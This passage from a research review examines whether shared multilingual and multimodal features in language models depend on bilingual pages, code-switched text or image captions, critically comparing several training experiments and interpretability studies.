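Shao and colleagues report average translation scores of 22.3 for all text, 9.8 without bilingual text, 20.2 with parallel text restored and 12.4 with code-switching restored. The last three don't match the scores in the table's rows, which average 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8, but the ranking is the same. Restoring the parallel text, around 0.3% of the corpus, recovered nearly all of the lost quality. The researchers call the contribution of code-switching minimal, which is true for German, but restoring it nearly doubled the score from Spanish to English.

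Part of the collapse has little to do with shared meaning. In a sample of 1,000 translations from English to German, the model trained without bilingual text wrote German only 43.6% of the time, compared with 86.6% for the model trained on everything. Otherwise it mostly repeated the English, even though every prompt contained five worked examples. Such prompts may fail to elicit translation from a model that has seen few translations, regardless of how much its features are shared between languages.

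But even when it did write German, it scored only 7.7, against 17.4 for the model trained on everything. Shao and colleagues read 100 of these German translations and found that they usually preserved who did what but lost the details. One translation omitted "immediately", and another changed "kids" to *Familie* ("family"). This fits the loose clustering by topic that co-occurrence can produce without translations.

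### Sentences stay aligned, words less so

*Alignment* is how close a model's representation of a sentence or word lies to that of its translation. Shao and colleagues measured it with 3,000 translated sentence pairs and 2,000 word pairs from a bilingual dictionary, counting how often the correct translation was the nearest candidate. At layer 12 of 24, removing the bilingual documents lowered this rate from 93.7% to 92.5% for sentences and from 68.7% to 55.1% for words. The drop for words was larger at layer 6, from 40.7% to 19.7%.

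The word scores count against a strict version of the paired-data explanation. If translations seen side by side were the only cause of sharing, word alignment should have dropped close to chance, about 1 in 2,000, but four fifths of it remained at layer 12. The test also compares the representations directly, without first fitting a rotation, so the remaining alignment can't come from German being stored as a rotated copy of English.

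It's less clear what kept the words aligned. Spelling is an obvious possibility. *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) reports that English and Dutch words with nearly the same spelling, such as "material" and "materiaal", align closely even in a model trained without code-switched text. If Shao and colleagues fed in the words on their own, identical spelling can't explain much, because a word spelled the same in both languages would match itself at every layer, and only 5.8% of the pairs matched at layer 0 in the model trained on everything. Similar spelling may explain much more, and so may translated or mixed text that the filter missed. The alignment could also come from statistical similarities between the languages or from an abstract representation of meaning.

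All four languages use the Latin alphabet, so the result may not apply to languages with different scripts. Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, found that adding code-switched text increases sharing between languages most when their scripts differ. Removing mixed text might therefore reduce sharing more between English and Chinese than it did between English and German.

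The sentence scores are less impressive than they look, because a sentence about an election in Vienna needs only a few matching words, or "2013" in both versions, to end up closer to its translation than to 2,999 other sentences. Scores above 90% also leave little room for differences to show. At layer 6, where the model trained on everything scored 60.6%, sentence alignment fell by 4.7 points. The word scores are arguably more relevant to the invariance claim, because researchers usually label a feature with a word or short phrase, such as "antonym" or "Golden Gate Bridge", and such a feature needs a finer match than a news sentence does.

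### Scores that had little room to fall

Using a range of standard benchmarks, Shao and colleagues found that other abilities changed little. But several of the scores could hardly have fallen, because they were already near chance. The table compares some of them with what a model would score by guessing.

| Test | Language | Guessing (approx.) | All text | No bilingual text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
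| Science questions (ARC) | German | 25% | 22.9% | 24.1% |
| Recognizing paraphrases (PAWS-X) | French | 50% | 52.6% | 47.9% |
| Recognizing paraphrases (PAWS-X) | Spanish | 50% | 50.1% | 53.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI) | German | 33% | 44.5% | 43.4% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | German | 25% | 34.8% | 35.0% |
| Choosing the right story ending (XStoryCloze) | Spanish | 50% | 62.3% | 61.6% |
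| Resolving pronouns (XWinograd) | French | 50% | 61.5% | 66.3% |

The model trained on all the data scored slightly below the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice German science questions. On paraphrases, both models scored at about chance. These results don't show that an ability survived the removal of bilingual text, because the model trained with that text showed no ability on these tests.

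Scores in the bottom four rows are clearly above chance and still didn't drop much. But each of these tests uses only one language. A model trained on 60 billion tokens of German may pick the right ending for a German passage without using anything it learned from English. Shao and colleagues reply, in effect, that there must be some transfer, because models trained on identical English text scored differently on English HellaSwag depending on their second language. Transfer could explain those differences, but with one run per model, they could also be noise.

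Their question-answering tests give much stronger evidence about sharing than the long list of benchmarks, because the passage is in one language and the question in another, and a model that guessed would get almost nothing right. In MLQA, the answer is in the language of the passage, and exact matches rose slightly without bilingual text, from 21.7% to 23.2%. XQuAD, as the researchers adapted it, requires an answer in the language of the question, and exact matches fell from 30.4% to 27.5%. Restoring the parallel text brought XQuAD to 31.7%, a little above the model trained on everything. Names and numbers that appear in both question and passage probably account for some of the correct answers. Even so, the scores moved by only a few points when they could have fallen much further, which supports the claim that sharing survives.

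### What "0%" means in an English–Finnish experiment

Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, tested the effect of adding translations rather than removing them. They trained four models of 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 80% English and 20% Finnish, with translated sentence pairs making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the total. English and Finnish differ greatly in grammar and vocabulary, so this should be a hard case for sharing. The pairs came in 60 formats, many of them explicit requests to translate, to keep the models from merely learning a layout.

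| Measure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Plots sentences along the two directions in which they vary most | English and Finnish overlap in the middle layers of all four models |
| Cosine similarity | Compares translations with random pairs of sentences | Translations are closer, but they are in an untrained network too |
| Canonical correlation | Looks for combinations of activity that rise and fall together in the two languages | Peaks at about 0.7 in all four models |
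| Language-specific neurons | Counts neurons whose activity gives away the language | Somewhat fewer in the models with parallel data |
| Control vectors | Pushes a model towards Finnish while it continues an English story | Fluency around 3.7 out of 4 in all four models |

The share of parallel data made little difference. Of 132,096 neurons, 496 were strongly tied to Finnish in the model trained with 0% parallel data, and 437 in the model trained with 5%. In every model, between 38% and 39% of neurons hardly distinguished the two languages. The 5% model's Finnish continuations fit the English story slightly better than the other models' did (2.5 out of 4, against 2.2 to 2.3), but it also wrote more coherent stories in general, so better sharing may not be the reason. The gap was clearer over the first 20,000 of about 95,000 training steps, when the Finnish continuations lost the least coherence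 in the 5% model and the most in the 0% model. This suggests that translations speed up sharing that would develop anyway.

Only some of these measures test for shared features. Canonical correlation allows a different linear map for each language, so a model that stored Finnish as a rotated copy of English would get a perfect score even if the two languages had no directions in common. A neuron whose activity doesn't reveal the language may respond to the same concept in both languages, or to something unrelated to concepts. The control vectors are stronger evidence because the model has to carry the content of an English story into Finnish, though the coherence scores suggest that much of that content is lost.

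The larger difficulty is that the training text for the 0% model very likely contained some parallel text. Leino and Tiedemann took their web text from FineWeb and FineWeb2, the same family of datasets that Shao and colleagues searched, and they removed low-quality pages but not bilingual ones. If Finnish pages resemble German, Spanish and French ones, about 0.3% of the text would be parallel. In a corpus of 200 billion tokens, that is some 600 million tokens, nearly a third of what Leino and Tiedemann deliberately added to make their 1% model. The true figure for Finnish could be well above or below this. They acknowledge that the web text may include parallel text and leave the question to future research.

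A second complication is that Leino and Tiedemann drew 5% of every model's training text, including the 0% model's, from the collection of translated sentences to keep the subject matter comparable. For the 0% model, the English and Finnish sentences must have been fed in separately. The collection has only about 4.5 billion tokens, and 5% of the corpus is 10 billion, so the model went through it more than twice on average. It was probably trained on many sentences in both languages, but never together. This is a sensible control for testing whether the side-by-side layout matters, but it also gives the two languages more content in common than ordinary web pages would.

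So the 0% model had no translations added, but it still had those already in its web text. The experiment shows that adding more brings little, which matters to anyone deciding what to put in a training set. It can't show that sharing would survive if the web's own translations were removed. Leino and Tiedemann's results would look the same if a few hundred million tokens of accidental parallel text were enough to produce the sharing on their own.

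### Leaving out English

Many bilingual pages pair English with another language, so a model trained without English text avoids much of the problem. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained such a model for *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, but they did so to test whether other languages share features only because the model routes everything through English.

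Their main models have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and learned from web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90%. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on each and gave every feature a language-entropy score. For a feature $f$, let $p_l(f)$ be the fraction of the text sequences activating it that are in language $l$. The score is

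$$H(f)=-\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5}p_l(f)\log p_l(f)$$

A feature that is active equally often in all five languages scores 1. It scores 0.43 if its activity is split evenly between two languages, and about 0.14 if 96% of the sequences that activate it are in one language and 1% are in each of the others. The average score, weighted towards frequently active features, was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the output. This held for every share of English. The model trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese showed the same pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6.

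That is good evidence against English as a necessary go-between. Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared space "a fundamental architectural property", but their experiments can't establish this because they never removed bilingual pages. The training text still included French pages with German passages, and Arabic and Chinese pages with English names and phrases. One of their results also counts against the claim. When English made up 90% of the training text, the model lacked a group of features for men and women on an Arabic prompt asking for the opposite of "men", although most of the other languages had it. The group appeared when English made up 50% and each of the other languages supplied about 440 million tokens instead of about 90 million. If sharing followed from the architecture alone, the amount of Arabic shouldn't matter so much.

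The entropy score is also limited because it measures how evenly a feature responds across languages, not whether it responds to the same meaning in each. A feature for commas would score close to 1, and so would a feature that responded equally often to dogs in English and bridges in French. Harrasse and colleagues address this with graphs of how features interact on particular prompts, in which middle-layer features seem to match in meaning across languages. But the researchers grouped the features by hand, based on their descriptions and strongest examples, for a small number of prompts.

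They also report that between 77% and 84% of the features specific to another language are also specific to English, and that this share rises with the proportion of English in the training text. This can hardly be right under their definition, which counts a feature as specific to French only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are French. Such a feature could also be specific to English only if exactly half of those sequences were French and the other half English.

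Harrasse and colleagues also trained a set of smaller models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, translated into all five languages. These models can't serve as evidence about unpaired data because the five corpora are translations of one another. Even if no story appears beside its translation, the languages describe the same events in the same proportions, which is ideal for matching them by their statistics. These models didn't show the rise in the middle layers, which the researchers attribute to the models having only four layers.

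### Models that know one language each

The surest way to keep translations out of a model's training data is to train it on only one language. Two models trained this way on different languages can't share a feature in the usual sense, because they are separate networks. But researchers can still check whether the two develop the same structure, and if they do, translations can't be the reason.

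Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same but Different*, compared GPT-2 small, trained on English, with a Chinese model of the same design. The task was to complete sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that has occurred only once. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 does this using *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens. Some heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name. To see which heads the answer depended on, Zhang and colleagues replaced the output of individual heads with their output on an altered sentence. They found nearly the same arrangement in the Chinese model.

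The two models differed in some ways. GPT-2 has heads that make the correct name less likely, while the Chinese model instead has one that suppresses the repeated name by another route. The Chinese model was also worse at the task, with the right name as its top answer 57.5% of the time against 97.5% for GPT-2. The resemblance is still striking, but it is in a procedure for finding and copying a name, which works the same way whatever the name refers to. It is little evidence of whether the two models represent dogs or bridges alike.

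Zhou and colleagues tested content more directly, with models from a family called Goldfish. Each learned from up to 1,000 megabytes of text in a single language and has its own vocabulary. The researchers ran translated sentences through the models for nine languages and asked whether two models agree on which sentences resemble each other. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' representations of the same sentences, with the average subtracted, the measure is

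$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

The score equals 1 if the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall scale. Over all 36 pairs of languages, it averaged 0.78 on one set of test sentences and 0.17 after the researchers shuffled the sentences of one language. It was higher for English and German (0.82) than for Chinese and Arabic (0.64), and it grew with the amount of training text. For single words matched between the sentences, it was only 0.38, compared with 0.03 after shuffling. The shuffled baseline doesn't completely isolate meaning, because a sentence and its translation also tend to have similar lengths and the same numerals and punctuation.

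They then looked for a rotation that would map one model's representations onto the other's, much as Conneau and colleagues had done for single words. They fitted it on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. The nearest sentence was the right translation 0.2% of the time without the rotation, which is close to guessing, and 88.7% of the time with it. More flexible maps did worse. The experiment uses parallel text only after both models have finished training. A rotation preserves all distances within a model's representations, so it can only reveal a similarity that was already there.

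The last test was causal. Zhou and colleagues gave the English model a sentence such as "The capital of France is" and took its activity at the word "France". They rotated this activity and inserted it into the German model at the point where a German sentence named another country. In 85% of cases, this made the German model give a higher probability to the capital of the inserted country. The German model's own activity for that country had this effect in 98% of cases, and random activity did in about 50%. Unrotated activity from the English model did worse than random activity. Across five target languages, including Japanese and Chinese, the rotated activity succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases.

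These numbers are somewhat weaker than they sound. The researchers write that the insertion flips the prediction, but they count any increase in probability as a success, even if another city remains the top answer. They also picked the starting layer that gave the best results for each language. Still, they had fitted the rotation on whole sentences, and it worked on single country names in an unrelated task, so similarities in sentence length or punctuation can't explain the result.

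The models were also close to monolingual. Zhou and colleagues checked 5,000 lines from each training corpus and found that at most 0.1% were English in the eight main non-English corpora, or about one megabyte of text at the largest corpus size. The check works line by line, so it would miss single English words. It also doesn't detect whether two corpora contain translations of the same documents. But no model was trained on the two versions together, which rules out learning from side-by-side translations.

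*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports a similar result using a different method. The researchers trained a program to predict star ratings from one language model's representations of product reviews, then applied it to reviews in another language, represented by a separate model for that language. The program did no better than guessing on the raw representations. It worked when the researchers instead described each review by its similarity to a fixed set of anchor texts, translated into each language.

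The one-language experiments make it hard to argue that translations create the common structure. Models each trained on text in one language arrange sentences in much the same way, as both the similar-statistics and the abstraction explanations predict. But the experiments don't explain why one model trained on two languages would put both arrangements in the same place. Gaber and colleagues' model, which had no shared tokens, did not. The models that Shao and colleagues trained without bilingual documents did, but they had tokens in common across all their languages. Most likely, something has to connect the languages, and shared tokens can largely do so when translations are scarce. These studies don't show what happens with ordinary web text in different scripts when bilingual pages and shared tokens are both removed.

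They also provide little evidence about sparse autoencoder features, on which most claims of invariance rest. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, propose to fill part of this gap by training a separate autoencoder on each Goldfish model, running the same translated sentences through all of them, and pairing up features of two languages whose activity rises and falls on the same sentences. Because the best match among thousands of features will look good even by chance, they would repeat the matching with the sentences shuffled and count only what exceeds that baseline. The two-page plan has no results yet. Zhou and Salhan expect the features common to every language to include those for punctuation, numerals and brackets, which would be universal but not very conceptual. A more direct test would be to train autoencoders on Shao and colleagues' public models and see whether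 features for ordinary words like "dog" still respond in both languages when the bilingual pages are removed from the training data.

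## Does adding code-switched text create the sharing?

When Shao and colleagues removed mixed-language pages from web text, English and other European languages stayed mostly aligned. An experiment that added mixed text to a small corpus seems to contradict this. Rooryck and colleagues trained small models on English, Dutch and Chinese, then checked how often the Chinese sentence nearest to an English one was its translation. This happened 61.4% of the time when the training data contained code-switched text and 5.5% when it didn't.

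### Rewriting two thirds of a small corpus

Rooryck and colleagues built models with about 98 million parameters for BabyLM, a competition that limits training data to 100 million words because children learn to talk from less than that. The researchers first put together a corpus with equal parts English, Dutch and Chinese, each document in one language. To make the code-switched version, they had a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rewrite two thirds of the documents. They asked it to translate roughly 25% to 45% of the content words in half of those documents, and about every second sentence in the other half. No document appears in two versions, so the small models couldn't match a text with its translation elsewhere in the corpus.

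Some of the rewriting is closer to translation than to code-switching. In one published example, a Dutch passage in which a grandfather snaps "Go, before it's too late!", the Dutch expressions for "go", "too late" and "grandfather" are each followed directly by their Chinese translation, which makes each pair a small piece of parallel data. In the two other published examples of switched words, the new words replace the originals, so it's unclear how common these glosses are.

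The test used 997 sentences in all three languages. Some sentences are close to almost everything, which would make them the nearest neighbor of many unrelated sentences, so the researchers adjusted the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between sentence $i$ and candidate $j$:

$$c_{ij}=2s_{ij}-r_i-r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the average similarity of sentence $i$ to its ten nearest candidates, and $r_j$ is the average similarity of candidate $j$ to its ten nearest sentences. If $r_i$ is 0.75, a popular candidate with a similarity of 0.80 and an $r_j$ of 0.79 scores 0.06. The true translation, with a similarity of 0.78 and an $r_j$ of 0.70, ranks higher with a score of 0.11.

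The table gives the percentage of sentences whose translation ranked first, averaged over eight training runs and over layers 6 to 11. Guessing would give 0.1%. In the last four rows, only a third of the original documents were candidates for mixing or translation.

| Training text | English–Dutch | English–Chinese | Dutch–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmixed documents | 78.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Switched words and switched sentences | 88.8 | 65.5 | 54.5 |
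| Switched words only | 85.5 | 48.1 | 38.5 |
| Switched sentences only | 86.1 | 46.6 | 37.4 |
| Documents followed by their translation | 86.0 | 25.3 | 20.6 |
| Word salad | 76.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

All these models were trained on documents in random order, but the 61.4% and 5.5% come from models trained on the corpus in stages, first with switched words, then with switched sentences, then with unmixed documents. The alignment developed in the first two stages and lasted through ten passes over unmixed text in the third. A model can therefore keep the effects of mixed text long after it was last trained on any.

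The nearest-neighbor score makes the unmixed models look worse than they are. In these models, the correct translation between English and Chinese had a median rank of 105 among 997 candidates, where chance would put it at 499. Rooryck and colleagues conclude that code-switching "sharpens" an existing alignment rather than creating one. That seems right, though leftover mixing may have contributed to the starting alignment. They removed Chinese passages only if Latin letters outnumbered Chinese characters, so English names and phrases could remain in the rest.

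At the layer where the code-switched models did best, they found the right English or Chinese sentence 68% of the time, compared with 7% for the unmixed models. But their CKA scores, which ignore rotation, differed much less, at 0.63 against 0.56. So the unmixed models may have arranged English and Chinese in roughly similar ways but in different places, much as Gaber and colleagues found for their two copies of English. If so, code-switching mainly brought the two arrangements together. Rooryck and colleagues give no CKA score for shuffled sentences, so it's hard to say how much of the 0.56 reflects meaning.

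Adding code-switched text raised the average score on the competition's tests by only 0.36 points when training went in stages, and made no significant difference when the training data was in random order. Nearly all of those tests use one language at a time, so a model could do well on them without sharing any features across languages.

### What the word salad rules out

To make the word salad, the researchers replaced roughly 35% of the longer words in a third of the documents with random words from another language. In Chinese documents, they inserted the foreign words rather than replacing words. English–Chinese retrieval was 4.2%, slightly lower than with no mixing. With sensible code-switching in a third of the documents, it was 48.1%.

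This rules out the idea that a model merges two languages simply because they appear in the same context. It is weaker evidence against the idea of a learned association. Random insertion destroys any link between "dog" and its Chinese equivalent, so a model that had only learned such links would fail on word salad too. Rooryck and colleagues infer that switching must be coherent in both grammar and meaning, but the control removes both at once, along with the topic. One could separate the topic from the other two by taking the foreign words from a translation of the same document and inserting them at random, which would keep the topic but break up the sentences.

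The row for translated documents is more surprising. Placing whole translations after the originals restored most of the lost translation ability in Shao and colleagues' models, but here it improved English–Chinese alignment only about half as much as switching words or sentences did. A plausible reason is that when the Chinese word for "swim" replaces the English one in an English sentence, the model must use it to predict the English words that follow, and the easiest way is for it to activate the same directions that "swim" would have. The model doesn't need to do this when a translation follows the original, because it can predict the translation by looking back. The models could also process only 1,024 tokens at a time, which may explain the result, since the translation of a long document may have been too far from the original for the models to use both.

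### Words that were never inserted

If the models had merely memorized which foreign word goes with which native one, only those words should have moved closer together. To test this, Rooryck and colleagues compared words that DeepSeek had inserted into foreign sentences with words it had neither inserted nor replaced, matching 1,102 pairs by part of speech, number of tokens and frequency. For each word, they averaged its representations in ordinary sentences and ranked the candidate translations.

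Code-switching raised the median percentile rank of the correct translation by 0.064 for inserted words and by 0.045 for words that were never inserted. Among 100 candidates, those are gains of about six places and four or five places. The words that were never inserted improved about 70% as much as the inserted ones, but they would not have improved at all if the model had only memorized a list of inserted words and their translations.

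However, "never inserted" refers only to the documents with switched words. The same words could appear in the documents with switched sentences, where a Chinese sentence about a dog might follow an English one about its owner. They could also appear next to inserted words. The researchers took each word's representation from the middle layers, in context, so it also carries information about neighboring words, which may have become better aligned. Repeating the test on the models trained with switched words but no switched sentences would rule out the influence of switched sentences.

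Even if the result held up there, it wouldn't establish abstraction. It does rule out the simplest version of association, in which each pair of words is learned as a separate fact. But a few direct links, combined with similar statistics across languages, could still have aligned the other words.

### When a dictionary does the switching

*Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (October 2026) found that code-switching made English–Chinese retrieval worse. In the study, Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn trained models of a similar size and design on 100 million words, but each covered only two languages. They tried four ways of switching about 10% of the words, varying whether the rate declined over training and whether only nouns, verbs and adjectives could be switched. Each score is how often an English sentence's translation ranked first among 1,000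 candidates.

| | English to Dutch | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No switching | 13.9% | 5.6% |
| Four kinds of switching | 17.2% to 30.5% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

Rooryck and colleagues' rewriting model could use a whole passage as context to choose a word that fit. Huang and colleagues used a dictionary, which they had to build themselves because the competition limited the data they could use. They extracted it statistically from film and television subtitles, using about 326,000 sentence pairs for Dutch and 504,000 for Chinese. The Chinese side began as single characters, which a program then joined into words, and they kept any entry that occurred at least twice. At each switch, their method used the most probable translation regardless of context, so the English word "bank" would get the same Chinese word whether it meant a financial institution or the side of a river.

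Some of this Chinese text may have been closer to word salad than to code-switching. The results resemble those for word salad, with retrieval slightly below the unmixed baseline. The models also did worse on Chinese tests taken without further training, where their average score fell by about four points. Huang and colleagues consider two explanations, the noisy dictionary and the distance between the languages. Distance alone can't explain the results, since Rooryck and colleagues got their largest gains on English and Chinese.

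The two studies also looked at different parts of the model. Huang and colleagues averaged token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up before its first layer. Rooryck and colleagues found that code-switching barely changed word representations at that point but changed them much more in the early layers that follow. The dictionary study could therefore have missed an improvement in those layers, although this would not explain the drop. Cosine similarity alone would have been misleading, because code-switching raised it between English and Chinese words both for translations and for random pairs.

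### Small training runs and large ones

In Shao and colleagues' experiment, code-switched pages helped little with translation or most other tests. Their models were about 14 times the size of Rooryck and colleagues', but other differences between the experiments explain much of the disagreement, so the results don't show that code-switching stops mattering at scale.

The most important difference between the two studies is script. Shao and colleagues used only languages with the Latin alphabet, so the fair comparison is with English and Dutch. On that pair, the small models already scored 78.5% without mixed text, and adding it raised the score by about ten points. English and Dutch also share far more tokens than English and Chinese do. The two studies hardly disagree on closely related languages.

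They also mean different things by code-switching. Shao and colleagues' category includes forum threads, product reviews and articles with foreign quotations. Their printed example is an English description of a festival at which people sing a local chant, and a reader could learn little about the chant's meaning from it. In DeepSeek's rewriting, most foreign words take the place of their translations. Code-switched pages made up between 1% and 2% of Shao and colleagues' training text, compared with two thirds of the documents in the small corpus. The large models were still trained on more code-switched text in total, over a billion tokens per language pair.

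The amount of ordinary text also differed. The small models had about 45 million tokens per language and went through them ten times, while the large ones had 60 billion, more than 1,000 times as much. With that much text, a model can learn in detail how each language uses its words, so statistical similarities between languages can do more to align them. Code-switching may be a shortcut to an alignment that more data would produce anyway. Leino and Tiedemann found something similar for translated sentences, which seemed mainly to speed up sharing.

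Translation scores and alignment scores respond to different kinds of data. In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) trained one 1.1-billion-parameter model with each sentence beside its translation, and another with the same sentences and translations scattered through the data. Translating from English to Chinese without worked examples, the first scored 12.1 BLEU and the second 1.0. Qorib and colleagues also report that a model trained to translate in one direction couldn't translate in the other, which suggests that translation is partly a separate skill and doesn't directly reflect shared meaning. Shao and colleagues measured alignment only in the model trained on all the data and the one trained without bilingual pages, so they don't report how code-switched pages alone affected alignment.

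The effect of code-switching in small models is also smaller on a more gradual measure. In *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026) trained models of 124 million parameters on 100 million words of invented family conversations. They then compared the models' similarities between English and Chinese words with human ratings. The correlation, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.25 to 0.30 when each conversation stayed in one language, 0.34 to 0.35 with code-switching, and about 0.05 for an English-only model. So most of the agreement was there without any mixed sentences. But the conditions favored sharing. The Chinese conversations were translated from the same English collection, so the subject matter was nearly identical in the two languages, and every turn in both began with an English label such as "Mom" or "Child", so they had shared tokens throughout.

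### Chinese without any English in it

Training a large model on languages in different scripts, without any mixed documents, would settle most of this. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) came close in *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of English and 600 million of Chinese. Their filter first looked for documents with characters of both scripts, which can catch single words that a sentence-by-sentence filter would miss. Only 0.4% of the English documents contained Chinese, but about half of the Chinese documents contained English. They replaced all of these mixed documents with unmixed ones. As a control, they kept the mixed documents and replaced the same number of unmixed ones instead.

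They measured alignment with the score from *MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024), which uses translated sentences to estimate how closely another language matches English inside a model. The score fell from 0.66 in the control to 0.43 without mixed documents. On the same measure, Rooryck and colleagues' small models scored 0.61 with code-switching and 0.07 without.

| Study | Model size | Chinese training text | *MEXA* score without mixed text | With mixed text |
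|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooryck and colleagues | 98 million | about 45 million tokens, repeated | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 600 million tokens | 0.43 | 0.66 |

The studies may combine layers differently, so their exact values may not be comparable. Still, the larger model kept about two thirds of its alignment, even though the filter removed translations, code-switching and most of the English names that could have served as anchors in Chinese text. This makes it unlikely that paired data is the only source of sharing. Numerals and punctuation remained, however, and could have linked the two languages.

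The fall to 0.43 may also overstate what mixing contributes. Chinese pages without English probably cover different topics, with less on software or medicine, where names like "Microsoft" and "CAR-T" are common. The control doesn't correct for this, because it keeps the mixed pages. Wang and colleagues' other results do support a real effect from mixing. When they wrote Chinese words into English documents, 100 million added tokens improved average Chinese test scores as much as 2 billion tokens of extra Chinese documents. Replacing English words or sentences worked better than adding a translation in parentheses, in line with the small models' results for translated documents.

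Because the training data had 100 English tokens for every Chinese one, the experiment can't show whether 0.43 is a limit or would change with more Chinese text. A fuller version would use tens of billions of tokens in each language, replace mixed documents with unmixed ones on the same subjects, and repeat the training several times. Another run could also give numerals and punctuation separate tokens in each language, so that the two languages shared no tokens. If the model's English and Chinese representations still converged, neither paired text nor shared tokens could be the reason. If the representations had similar structures but stayed separate, a feature could respond to both languages only when the training data linked them.

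## Do features shared by text and pictures depend on captions?

English and Chinese pages share numerals, punctuation and the occasional foreign name, but a photograph shares no tokens with a sentence. A model therefore needs some other way to connect pictures to text, and captions are the obvious candidate. The model may learn a concept from text and need captions only to connect pictures to it, or it may learn only the particular combinations of picture and word in its captioned images.

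### Three ways to connect pictures with words

*Contrastive training*, the method by which CLIP learns to match images with their captions, relies entirely on pairs. One network turns images into vectors, another does the same for captions, and training takes a batch of pairs at a time. For an image $x_i$ with caption $y_i$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp\left(s(x_i,y_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(s(x_i,y_j)/\tau\right)}$$

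where $s$ is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and the constant $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences in similarity count. A matching term does the same for each caption. The loss rewards anything in the image that helps to pick out the right caption, including words that are visible in it.

An *adapter* is a small network that connects an already trained image encoder to an already trained language model by converting the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process like tokens. LLaVA, a widely studied open model, works this way. Its image encoder comes from CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions, and its adapter was also trained using captions.

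In *joint training*, one model learns from documents that keep text and images in their original order. Anthropic lists this kind of data for Claude Opus 5. Besides captioned images, these documents contain an image equivalent of code-switching, where a picture appears among the text without a caption naming what it shows. For example, an article about fog may include a photograph of a bridge that no caption names.

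| Method | What links the two media in training | What the model learns without such links |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training | A caption for every image | Nothing |
| Adapter | Captions or questions about images, plus any captions that trained the image encoder | Everything the language model learned from text |
| Joint training | Captions, and images placed among related text | Whatever it learns from documents without images |

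The most direct test would copy Shao and colleagues' experiment with bilingual pages by training one model on documents that mix text and images, and another on the same documents without their captions. Less directly, researchers can withhold particular words from the image training, train small networks without image-text pairs, or teach a finished model new words.

### Neurons that could read

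The term "multimodal neuron" became known through CLIP. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described a CLIP neuron that responded to both pictures of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". The paper compared such neurons to cells in the human brain that respond to one person in many forms.

These neurons are in CLIP's image encoder, which never receives typed text, so the word "spider" reached the neuron as a picture of letters. The finding is therefore about different kinds of images (photographs, drawings and writing), whereas the later claims about Claude are about pictures and typed text.

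CLIP's ability to read also made it easy to fool. The Decoder reported that CLIP mistook an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note for an iPod, and a dog for a pizza when the word "pizza" was in the picture. OpenAI, which built CLIP, attributed the weakness to the model's "degree of abstraction". That explanation fits another example, in which dollar signs over a poodle led CLIP to see a piggy bank. The iPod mistake has a simpler explanation, which is that CLIP models learn to read from captions that repeat the writing in their images.

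A feature that is active on photographs of pizza boxes, menus and restaurant fronts may therefore seem to recognize pizza when it is responding only to the written word. To check, a researcher can edit one photograph, such as a pizza under a sign that reads "pizza", and run each version through the model.

| Version of the picture | If the feature responds to the object | If it responds to the writing |
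|---|---|---|
| Original | Active | Active |
| Writing painted out | Active | Inactive |
| An equal area of background painted out | Active | Active |
| "Pizza" replaced by "violin" | Active | Inactive |
| The word "pizza" on a blank wall | Inactive | Active |

The version with the painted-out background tests whether the editing itself disturbs the feature. A feature may also respond to both the object and the writing, as the Spider-Man neuron did. If so, it should be active on all five versions.

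Adding a conflicting word to a picture is the most striking test, but painting out existing writing is a clearer one. CLIP compresses a whole image into one vector, and cosine similarity ignores the length of that vector. If the word "violin" takes up part of it, less is left for the pizza, so similarity to the pizza caption can fall even though the network still recognizes the food. Painting out the writing doesn't add anything that competes with the food in this way. If the feature stays active after the writing is gone, reading can't be the whole explanation.

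### Text features that respond to pictures

With adapter models, researchers can check whether a feature existed before the model received any images. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2B, a text-only model from Google, to a LLaVA model built on Gemma. They used pictures from CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 categories. The images are only 32 pixels wide, too small for much legible writing.

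At the input layer, the most common feature on dolphin pictures concerned cooking recipes and server deployment, and was active on 30 of 100 pictures. At layer 10, a feature for underwater animals and marine research was active on 88 of 100. So the pictures activated a direction that a model had already learned from text. Captions taught LLaVA to make that connection, but they can't have created the direction. This test separates learning a direction from connecting pictures to it better than Anthropic's test with bridge photographs did, because Anthropic's model had already learned from images when the researchers trained the dictionary.

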